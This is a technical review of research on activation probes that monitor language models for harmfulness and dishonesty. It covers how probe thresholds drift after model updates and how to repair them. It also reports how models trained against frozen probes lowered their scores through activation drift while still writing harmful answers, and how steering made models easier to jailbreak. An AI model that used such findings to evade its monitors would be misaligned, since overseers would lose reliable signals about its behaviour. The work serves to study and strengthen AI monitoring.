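| Up by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The bottom row closely resembles the change between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B's chat model. The probe's detection rate for harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This was the only case where the monitor failed open. In the ten cells with too many false alarms, the probe also caught more harmful prompts than before.

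A shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate more when the target is strict, because few scores lie beyond the threshold to begin with. In the toy model, a target of 5% needs a threshold of about 1.64, and adding 1 to every score raises the rate fivefold, to about 26%, compared with a ninefold increase at the 1% target. When the base version of Gemma-2-9B became a chat model, false positives rose 6.8-fold at a 1% target and threefold at 5%. A looser target doesn't solve the problem, because the operator still gets many more false alarms in absolute terms.

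Overall similarity between the models is also a poor guide to whether a probe will still work. On a common measure of activation similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the probe's false-positive rate still roughly tripled.

A probe with the right false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless prompts can still perform badly on difficult ones. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-alarm rate on the main test data was only 1.2 times its old value, but the probe raised 2.2 times as many false alarms as before on XSTest's safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

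Updates that start from a base model changed the rate more. It at least doubled in eight of the nine cells in the first group of tests, which all start from base models. In the second group, which nearly all start from chat models, it at least doubled or halved in three of the nine. But Shire and Kim gave the models in the first group raw prompts and the chat models in the second their usual templates, so the prompt format may explain some of the difference. *The Base Case*, an anonymous 2026 submission that they also summarise, reports a similar pattern. It set probes on versions of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B to a 5% false-positive rate, and found that the probes' rankings survived later training but the rate drifted. Updates to a model that had already had some post-training changed the rate less than updates to the base model.

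### Mean and spread explain most of the change

In real updates the scores can spread out as well as shift. Shire and Kim therefore model the change with two quantities, or moments. If harmless scores had mean μ₀ and spread σ₀ before the update, and have μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model assigns each prompt a new score:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In the toy example, suppose the update raises the mean score of harmless prompts from 0 to 1 and the spread from 1 to 1.5. A prompt that scored 0.9 before the update now scores 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35, just above the threshold. Because about 19% of harmless prompts scored at least that high before, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 19%. The shift in the mean alone would have raised it to 9%, and the wider spread alone to 6%.

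The researchers recorded their predictions for 63 cells before any of the scores existed. Their model estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the cells, compared with 73.0% for a model that allowed only a shift. Many of the cells had barely moved, which made them easy to predict. In the 22 cells that had moved more, the figures were 77% and 41%.

The two-moment model can explain a change only after it has happened, because it needs the mean and spread of the new scores. An operator can get those by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model. Shire and Kim built a check that uses the two moments to estimate the new false-positive rate and raises an alert if the rate has doubled or halved. Over 156 combinations of update and layer, it detected 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones, while a check based on AUROC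 detected 2% of the damaged cases. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the estimate (94% and 89%), so an operator doesn't need the two-moment model to find the problem.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the ranking is intact, the easiest repair is to move the threshold. The operator scores the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and sets the threshold at the value that only 1% of them reach. In the toy example where every score rises by 1, the threshold moves from 2.33 to 3.33, and both error rates return to their old values.

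Re-setting the threshold with stored prompts brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine cells where Shire and Kim report this repair. A new threshold can't restore any ability the probe has lost to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after it with the new threshold. The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic that the original threshold was meant for. According to the summary of *The Base Case*, re-setting the threshold with prompts from a different population left the false-positive rate off target.

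Realignment is less reliable for this purpose. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix A, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods on their 18 cells and nine fine-tuning runs. With ridge regression, which allows any linear map but penalises large entries, the false-positive rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With the Procrustes method, which allows only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. The probes still ranked prompts well after either method.

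A map fitted to bring activations close to their old values on average may still change the highest scores among harmless inputs. For example, if realignment returns the mean of the harmless scores to 0 but leaves their standard deviation at 0.8 instead of 1, a threshold of 2.33 is 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate is about 0.2% instead of 1%. After Procrustes realignment, the two-moment model accounted for the remaining error to within a factor of 1.5 in every case, so incorrect means and standard deviations explain most of that error. An operator should therefore measure the false-positive rate again after realigning and reset the threshold if necessary.

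Another repair, re-centring the activations on recent traffic, fails if the traffic has a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts from the probe's training data. Half the training prompts were harmful, so their average lay between the two classes. Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so re-centring on it moves harmless prompts towards that midpoint. In the nine cells, false positives rose to between 5 and 24 times the target, which was usually worse than doing nothing.

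These checks and repairs are meant for ordinary updates. Shire and Kim found that an attacker who controls the update or the stored prompts can defeat some of them.

### Safety training disturbs the probe most

Safety training can disrupt a monitor meant to work alongside it. Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Mistral-7B on Alpaca's everyday instructions and on two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. With the same amount of training, the safety data changed the probe's false-positive rate 5.4 to 7.0 times as much as Alpaca did.

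These multiples understate the practical difference because they compare errors on a logarithmic scale, averaged over layers. After 25 training steps, the rate at a typical layer was wrong by a factor of about 10 with PKU-SafeRLHF and about 1.6 with Alpaca. In all three collections, the damage was greatest after only 25 steps.

A likely reason is that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the activation space that the probe treats as harmful. For PKU-SafeRLHF after 25 steps, the average shift was nearly at right angles to the probe's direction (cosine about 0.04), but it was about 51 units long, so it moved prompts roughly 51 × 0.04, or 2 units, along that direction. For Alpaca, the shift was 29 units long with a cosine of only −0.001, so it moved prompts about 0.04 units the other way. Shire and Kim offer this explanation as an interpretation and don't claim to have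 shown the cause.

The result has two important weaknesses. Each collection had only one training run at each length, so nobody knows how much the ratio would vary with a different random seed. The HH-harmless conversations also included some of the prompts used to test the probe. An exact-match search found no overlap for PKU-SafeRLHF, where the ratio was 5.5 to 5.8, but it couldn't rule out paraphrases.

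Duan's results provide some independent support. The harmfulness probes that needed realignment had mostly deteriorated after safety fine-tuning, while privacy fine-tuning lowered their AUROC by only 0.017. Privacy fine-tuning damaged privacy probes the most. A probe seems particularly at risk when training targets the subject it monitors, although the stable refusal-compliance probes are an exception.

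Safety training did interfere with the probe, but it didn't create the blind spot that Barez and colleagues feared. After the training, the probe flagged too many prompts, and it also caught more of the harmful ones. Training on everyday instructions like Alpaca's weakened refusal most reliably in Cao and colleagues' chat models, but it hardly disturbed the probe here. Testing one safeguard after an update therefore doesn't show whether the other still works.

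### Why a large rotation can cost little

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model. One was the developer's own chat version, and the other was a version that DeepSeek had distilled, meaning fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027.

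Basic geometry explains most of this. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and let d be the distance between their centres divided by their spread. If the direction rotates by an angle θ, a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of that separation:

AUROC = Φ(d cos θ / √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If a refitted probe would have an AUROC of 0.95, d is about 2.3. A 30° rotation leaves the frozen probe with 87% of that value, or about 2.0, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC falls to 0.5 only when the rotation reaches 90°.

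On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the formula predicts from the angles alone. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The successors also separated the classes slightly better than the base models did, which offset some of the loss. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the whole activation space seems to have reorganised, much as Maruyama and Pace found in Olmo.

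Tsatsos concludes that probes can be reused on such successors, but the evidence is about how well the probes rank prompts. On a second set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% when applied to the base models and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. An operator who reused a probe because of its AUROC would still have to set a new threshold.

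### Reading angles instead of activations

Some researchers have tried to build a probe that depends less on a particular model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each prompt by its angles to a fixed list of example prompts, called anchors. If x is the prompt's activation and aᵢ is the activation of anchor i, the prompt's i-th coordinate is:

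rᵢ = arccos(x·aᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖aᵢ‖))

Rotating the prompt and the anchors together leaves every angle between them unchanged, so a probe trained on those angles should still work. The "global" version joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

One study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on a few hundred examples of refusal, then tested frozen probes on XSTest. AUROC fell by 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.042 for global anchored probes. Quantisation alone lowered the ordinary probes' AUROC by at most 0.003 in the larger model and 0.036 in the smaller one.

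The improvement probably comes more from combining layers than from using angles. In these tests, the anchors kept their activations from the original model, so a shared rotation couldn't cancel out. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model would let it cancel, but this gave the global probes no consistent benefit. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time also did worse than ordinary ones in most tests on the 7B model, by as much as 0.130. An ordinary probe that reads several layers at once might therefore do nearly as well as the global probes.

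With anchors, the same probe can also work on a model with a different number of layers or a different activation size. Across six models, probes for unsafe answers kept about 85% of their advantage over guessing when Bakker and Louizos moved them to another model. The method failed on some newer models. On GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC was 0.575 for one set of prompts, though so few of that model's answers were unsafe that the estimate is very uncertain.

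### Why the studies disagree about AUROC

The studies agree that quantisation usually does little harm to a probe's ranking, but not on how much harm training does.

| Study | Update | Layers that the probes read | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA | Six fixed layers | Median −0.037 |
| Bakker and Louizos | LoRA and QLoRA on refusals | Six fixed layers | Averages of −0.048 to −0.098 |
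| Shire and Kim | Public releases | The best layer in the original model | −0.006 to +0.005 |
| Shire and Kim | LoRA | The best layer in the original model | Median −0.009 |
| Tsatsos | Distillation and chat training | The best layer in the original model | −0.011 to +0.027 |

The choice of layer probably accounts for part of the gap. A developer would normally use the layer where the probe works best, while an average over fixed layers includes some that a developer wouldn't choose. At the other layers Shire and Kim looked at, AUROC fell by up to 0.106. With a probe that was freer to fit its training data closely, the largest fall was 0.157, so how a developer trains the probe matters too.

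The token a probe reads may matter as much as the layer. Duan read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, at or near where Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakens the harmfulness signal. Shire and Kim averaged over all the request's tokens, and Tsatsos over the last eight. When Shire and Kim switched to the last template token, AUROC in one of their cells fell by 0.048, just short of what Duan counts as a large drop. They also reselected the layer for that test, so the token may not be the only cause.

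Whether a probe still works may also depend on the kind of update. Turning a base model into a chat model often makes harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, which can hide the accuracy a probe loses when the direction separating them rotates. Brief fine-tuning on refusals may not make the prompts easier to separate.

Two studies tested XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-7B at the same six layers but got different results. In Duan's repair experiment, the median fall was at most 0.010 for any of three kinds of fine-tuning, while Bakker and Louizos report average falls of 0.048 to 0.081. The gap might arise because a few badly damaged layers would raise the average fall more than the median, or because the studies used different fine-tuning data, but neither explanation has been tested.

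Simulated updates have damaged probes much more than real ones. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues disturbed a safety classifier's input vectors by an amount they equate to a rotation of about 1°. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. Yet Tsatsos measured rotations of up to 35° in real successor models with almost no loss of performance. The size of a disturbance is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless its direction is also known, so developers should test a probe on the real updated model to find out whether it still works.

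## What happens to a probe when the model is trained against it?

Ordinary updates disturb probes by accident, but a developer can also train a model to lower a probe's score. The probe is then both the monitor and the training target, and the model may learn to lower the score without behaving any better. In the experiments so far, this happened when the probe stayed fixed. When researchers kept refitting the probe, harmful and dishonest answers became much rarer, and newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty.

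### A penalty and an anchor

The most detailed study is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen. At each training step, the model answers 16 prompts, half of them harmful. The probe gives every token of the answers a score z, which is above 0 if the token looks harmful. The researchers then use LoRA to reduce this loss:

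loss = average over answer tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

The first term is the penalty, which is 2 for a token that scores 1, 0.5 for a token that scores −0.5, and zero for a token that scores −1 or below. Training therefore stops lowering the scores of tokens that are already well inside the harmless region.

The KL term anchors the model to its original predictions on ordinary instructions. Suppose the original model gave two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.5 each:

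KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

With β = 16, one of the values in the study, this adds about 3.1 to the loss, more than the penalty for a token that scores 1. The anchor covers only harmless exchanges, so it doesn't tie the model to its original harmful answers, but the loss also doesn't specify what a good answer to a harmful request would be.

### Why refitting changes the result

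The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe:

- **Frozen:** the probe keeps its original weights throughout.
- **Continually updated:** after each change to the model, the probe resumes training from its current weights.
- **Restarted:** after each change to the model, the researchers discard the probe and train a new one.

Updating and restarting use the same 1,500 labelled answers, half of them harmful. The researchers run these answers through the current model to get fresh activations.

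A model can avoid a probe's penalty without changing its answers, as a toy model with two-number activations shows. The probe's score is the first number minus 1. The average harmful activation, (2, 1), scores 1 and incurs a penalty of 2, while the average harmless activation, (0, 1), scores −1 and incurs none. Shifting every activation by (−2, 0) moves the harmful average to (0, 1), which reduces its penalty to zero. If the later layers adjust to the shift, the model can keep writing the same harmful answers, and a refitted probe would still separate the two averages.

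Refitting the probe removes any lasting benefit from the shift. The activations for the labelled answers have shifted too, so the new boundary lies halfway between their new averages, and the harmful average scores 1 again. To keep the penalty low, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those for harmless text, and the simplest way to do that is to write harmless text. The model may not do this, because the activations for its own answers could come to differ from those for the labelled answers, so the researchers also had a language model judge how harmful the answers were.

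### Three regimes compared

The harmfulness experiments started from two models that rarely refuse: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal directions the researchers had removed. The researchers trained each model against a single linear probe and against a "polytope", a set of 16 probes that read nonlinear features. The polytope flags a token if any of its probes does.

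The table shows the average harmfulness of answers to 40 new requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows the AUROC of a linear probe trained from scratch on the finished model, at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: new probe's AUROC | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: new probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
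| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Linear probe, restarted | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Polytope, restarted | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The penalty from the frozen probes fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Activations for harmful and harmless answers moved together across the fixed boundary, much as in the toy model. This is drift, and the new probes' AUROC shows that the concept could still be read from the activations.

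Refitting the probe made the models far less harmful, whether the probe was updated or restarted. The differences between the two methods are too small to interpret, since the Llama model trained against the updated linear probe scored 0.22 in one evaluation and 0.35 in another. The researchers chose versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability, so a large loss of ability doesn't explain the safety gains.

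The refitted probes in the harmfulness study rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. Some of this rotation could be noise from fitting, especially where each refit started from scratch, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the harmfulness direction changed completely. A probe's weights are a noisy guide to where a concept lies. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes on different samples of the same data, all from one unchanged model. The probes' weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, an angle of about 76°.

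The new probes lost at most 0.04 of AUROC, which could still matter at a strict threshold. If the scores for harmful and harmless text follow bell curves of equal width, a fall from 0.88 to 0.84 lowers the share of harmful text caught at a 1% false-positive rate from about 25% to 18%. Neither rate would be good enough for a production monitor. On other collections of text, the largest fall was from 0.97 to 0.91.

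It is also unclear how much of this AUROC reflects harm itself. In one example, a trained model answered a request about a bomb with a harmless recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe may be responding partly to alarming words, as Wang and colleagues found with other harmfulness probes. The main test also used held-out answers from the labelled dataset, so it doesn't show how well a new probe would detect the trained model's own harmful answers.

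*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, describes the same three regimes and the same kinds of anchor and starting model, and also reports that activations shift so that a frozen probe no longer detects them. Although the later paper doesn't cite it, it is probably an earlier version of the same work, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication. The workshop paper reports that new probes worked at every layer, but the later paper found that restarting the probe made some late layers harder to read.

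### What the models wrote instead

The models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but had no usable content, and many, particularly from Mistral, broke down into repetition or empty text. The loss doesn't specify a good answer, so broken text can satisfy it as well as a polite refusal can.

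Removing refusal directions had little effect on the models trained against updated probes, because they don't rely on refusal. Their harmfulness changed by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the ordinary Llama chat model's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The training also protected models better than DPO did when an attacker supplied the opening words of an answer. With 750 examples of each kind, Mistral's harmfulness under this attack was 0.03 after training against the updated linear probe and 0.66 after DPO.

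Further training undid the protection, however. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against the updated polytope from 0.09 to 0.83, but raised the ordinary chat model's only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest that the new training overrides the small LoRA addition that made the model safer, but they haven't tested this. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model couldn't rely on this method alone.

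### Training against a lie detector

The same researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes they had fitted to examples of a model lying on instruction. They then tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict the answers it gives when asked neutrally. The share of answers without such a contradiction rose from 47% to 63% with an updated linear probe, and to 75% with an updated set of linear probes. The training did not reduce the model's general ability.

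The answers also stayed coherent after training. When prompted for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model wrote about made-up whistleblowers and suppressed records, while a trained model responded that there was overwhelming fossil evidence that it did.

After the model was trained, new linear probes detected instructed lies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. On MASK, which tests for lies told under pressure, they reached only 0.69 to 0.72. Training caused little of that gap, because a probe on the original model reached only 0.73 on MASK. The probes' success on instructed lies is therefore weak evidence that a developer could monitor lies told under pressure, which matter more.

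### Do new probes still detect toxicity?

Wehner and Fritz studied toxicity in Gemma-3-1B, using a version without safety training. They tested two ways of training with probes:

- **DPO:** the base model wrote five answers to each prompt. The answer with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the answer with the highest became the rejected one.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model trained on toxic comments, with the probe's estimate of toxicity added to the loss. The probes were frozen.

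For comparison, they also ran DPO with a text classifier choosing the answers, and fine-tuning without a penalty. They then measured the AUROC of probes held out of training and of new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic answers | Held-out probes' AUROC | New probes' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
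| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After every run that used a probe, new probes still detected toxicity well. Surprisingly, detection suffered most after DPO with the text classifier, which didn't involve a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe uses. This is doubtful, because both methods train the model only on pairs of texts, and no gradient passes through the probe. The model trained with the classifier also gave the fewest toxic answers, and those that remained may have been milder and harder to detect.

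Chance could also explain much of the pattern. Each condition had only one training run, and each toxicity rate comes from 100 answers, so the penalty's apparent benefit in fine-tuning is a difference of three answers. The experiment is useful mainly because, unlike the main harmfulness test, it tested probes on text that the trained model had written.

The probes used in fine-tuning lost some accuracy, with AUROC falling from 0.974 to 0.942 when only one probe was used. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order. If so, moving the threshold would repair much of the damage. They also conclude that an operator who can retrain probes has little need to keep a large held-out set.

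### The Goodhart argument

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Critics apply it to training a model against a probe, which some call "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes quotes a short version of the argument from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026): "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The argument depends on four premises, and the experiments bear on each differently.

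**A probe's score can fall without the behaviour improving**, as the frozen-probe results confirm. A developer who watched only the training loss would have seen it reach zero and assumed the model was safe.

Models trained against frozen probes learned to evade them before learning to behave better. This was not true of refitted probes, since refitting removed the easiest form of evasion, but the models often wrote nonsense instead of behaving better. Two small studies can't settle whether refitting prevents evasion, especially since, as Wehner and Fritz note, other researchers have found that models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations.

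The evidence so far suggests that evading one probe does not defeat the others, since new linear probes recovered the concept in every regime. Refitting a probe puts pressure on each new direction in turn, but in Mistral it did little or no more lasting damage than keeping the probe frozen. New probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 after training against a refitted polytope and 0.85 after training against a frozen one. Longer training could still produce a difference, as these runs lasted 50 steps of 16 prompts, or 800 answers, and a commercial developer could apply far more pressure.

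The experiments offer little reassurance about cases where the developer has no other way to notice that a probe has failed. The researchers knew that the frozen probes had failed because anyone reading the answers could tell whether they explained how to build a bomb or insulted someone. Developers most want internal monitors for behaviour that the text doesn't reveal, such as deliberate deception, and in those cases they might see only the falling penalty.

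Byrnes accepts that the argument applies to straightforward training of language models, but proposes an exception for systems whose training signal can't directly change the representations that the detector reads. In these systems, the signal creates no direct pressure to hide from the detector, though it could still reinforce an evasive strategy the system came across by chance.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use a design with some of this protection. They trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims, using probes to supply the reward. During training, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text written by the model being trained. That model therefore couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations, but it could still do so by writing text that misled the frozen copy. The full system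 reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. The rest came from corrections prompted by the monitoring probes.

The evidence for the reply to the Goodhart argument therefore comes from models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and from concepts that are easy to label. Refitting a probe also requires labels that stay trustworthy. A developer can reuse a fixed set of harmful texts indefinitely, because instructions for making a bomb are harmful whichever model reads them. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model that wrote it represents as true, so old labels may not fit a retrained model. The developer would then need new labels from a lie-detection method that the training hasn't compromised.

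## How can safety measures be combined without one disabling another?

No known method guarantees that one safety measure will leave another intact. Developers can reduce the risk by making changes in a sensible order and protecting the signals that other safeguards need, but they still have to retest every safeguard after each change. Studies that measured these interactions directly found that changes often had effects in areas the developer wasn't trying to change.

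### Side effects between safety, fairness and privacy

*From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 defended models with their originals. Five of the models had defences aimed at safety, four at fairness and five at privacy, covering 12 defence strategies in total. Its framework, CrossRiskEval, scores nine risks before and after a defence is applied. The table shows some of the relative changes, where +100% means that a risk doubled. A dash marks the area that the defence targets.

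| Defence | Aim | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Requests for private data answered | Email addresses leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (Zephyr) | Safety | – | – | −37% | +27% |
| Safe RLHF (Alpaca) | Safety | – | – | −83% | +3% |
| Safe Unlearning (Mistral) | Safety | – | – | +6% | +52% |
| DAMA (Llama 2 7B) | Fairness | +72% | +20% | +92% | +21% |
| DPO (Mistral) | Fairness | +9% | +10% | +5% | +71% |
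| Differential privacy (Llama 2) | Privacy | +45% | +7% | – | – |
| Gradient-difference unlearning (Llama 2) | Privacy | +2% | +100% | – | – |

After RMU, Zephyr refused more requests for private information but leaked more email addresses from its training data when prompted to complete them. A developer who tested only direct requests would have concluded that privacy had improved. DAMA, which edits weights to reduce gender stereotypes, made Llama 2 more likely to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones.

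The effects were also uneven. All four fairness defences increased all three privacy risks, while the privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness.

These percentages are relative changes, so they can look large when the original risk was small. A rise from 1% to 2%, for example, counts as +100%. The significance tests compare five runs with different random seeds, so they don't show whether a result would hold for a different set of prompts. Even a 0.95% change in one fairness risk counted as significant under these tests.

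Meng and colleagues attribute the side effects to "conflict-entangled" neurons, which increase one risk and reduce another. In one Mistral model, they found about 458 neurons that mattered for fairness, 26 of which had the opposite effect on privacy. After most defences, a majority of such neurons had changed in the direction that would produce the observed side effect. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that these neurons cause the side effects. A stronger test would be to freeze them while training the defence and check whether the side effects disappeared. The researchers suggest such a defence but didn't build one.

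### Overlap is a poor predictor of interference

Behaviours can also share directions in activation space. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represented each behaviour by a plane, which consists of all the combinations of two directions. They measured how much two planes coincide:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂) / 2

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the principal angles between the planes. If two planes share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

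The main experiment used five categories of request that a model might refuse, including deceptive requests, sexual content and copyright violations. The researchers projected out one category's plane and measured how the model's preference for the word "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" changed in every category. In Llama-3-8B, the log-odds between the two words changed by an average of 4.06 in the targeted category and 3.71 in the others. A change of 4 shifts the odds by a factor of about 55. Removing random planes had effects at least 147 times smaller in all three models compared.

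Interference was often mainly one-way. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the plane for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual content, while the reverse had little effect. Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in data on jailbreaks and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). But they compared categories only within each collection, so the results don't show that an intervention on refusal changes sycophancy.

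A developer can't rely on overlap to predict these effects, because its correlation with their size was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. Sharma and colleagues propose that a category also causes more interference when its plane lies close to the directions that track the model's final decision. Their evidence is mixed, because in one of their analyses of larger models, stronger effects went with greater distance.

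Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, did test effects across different behaviours. They steered three models to change refusal, bias or hallucination, then measured the behaviours they hadn't targeted. Removing refusal reduced performance on questions of commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. They summarise such side effects as:

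entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. If three other scores change by +10, −10 and 0 points, the average change is zero, but the entanglement is about 8.2.

### Steering that looks safe until someone attacks it

Interference can be invisible on ordinary harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used steering to reduce over-refusal, which is a model's tendency to decline harmless requests that sound dangerous. One of their five methods, partial orthogonalisation, tries to protect real refusals. It computes a direction f for mistaken refusals and a unit direction r for correct ones, then removes the part they share:

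w = f − (f·r)r

The method scales w to length one and projects it out of the model's activations. Since w is at right angles to r, this shouldn't affect correct refusals. The table gives results before and after steering. A classifier rates the answers' safety, and 1 is the safest score.

| Model | Harmless look-alikes answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbroken requests |
|---|---|---|---|
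| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

Safety on plain requests hardly changed, but every model became easier to jailbreak. The other four methods also reduced safety under attack, by 0.05 to 0.30, even when their training data included correct refusals.

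Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores at least 1. A plain harmful request scores 3, a harmless request that looks harmful scores 1.3, and a jailbroken request scores 1.2. If steering lowers every score by 0.5, the model still refuses the plain harmful request and now answers the harmless one, but it also answers the jailbroken one.

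### Does the order of changes matter?

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of knowledge editing, compression and unlearning, mostly on Llama-3 8B. Knowledge editing changes particular facts that a model has learned. If a and b are an intervention's success rates, from 0 to 1, under the two possible orders, their two measures are:

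order-free error = 1 − the larger of a and b

order sensitivity = |a − b|

When edits made by fine-tuning were combined with GPTQ compression, they succeeded 79% of the time in the better order and 43% in the worse. Editing first was generally better with GPTQ, while compressing first was better with AWQ. Unlearning usually worked better before compression.

Some pairs of methods hardly interfered with each other. For example, RMU and editing worked about equally well in either order. But when gradient-difference unlearning replaced RMU, fine-tuned edits succeeded 99% of the time in one order and 32% in the other. Many of these differences did not show up in general ability scores. For one pair, the order changed editing success by 24 points but barely changed the MMLU score.

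These 2024 experiments didn't measure refusal or monitoring, so they can't show which order best preserves a safeguard. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) offer the more general rule that a later defence conflicts with an earlier one if it removes something the earlier one uses or overrides the earlier one's changes. For example, some watermarks rely on a classifier reacting to a hidden pattern in its input, and training the classifier to resist manipulated inputs can suppress that reaction.

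Across 30 new combinations, the rule predicted compatibility with a balanced accuracy of 86%. A simpler rule, which treats defences as compatible if they act at different stages of development, scored 36%. Duddu and colleagues tested classifiers, where it is fairly clear what each defence uses, but the developer of a language model often doesn't know which signals a safeguard needs and has to find out by experiment.

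### A test to run before and after each change

The test needs a fixed set of harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and jailbroken requests that played no part in training the model, probes or steering vectors. The developer takes four measurements on the original model and repeats them on the changed one:

1. **Frozen probe:** run the existing probe and record its AUROC and its false-positive rate at the existing threshold.
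2. **Refitted probe:** train a new probe on separate data from the changed model, then score it on the fixed test set.
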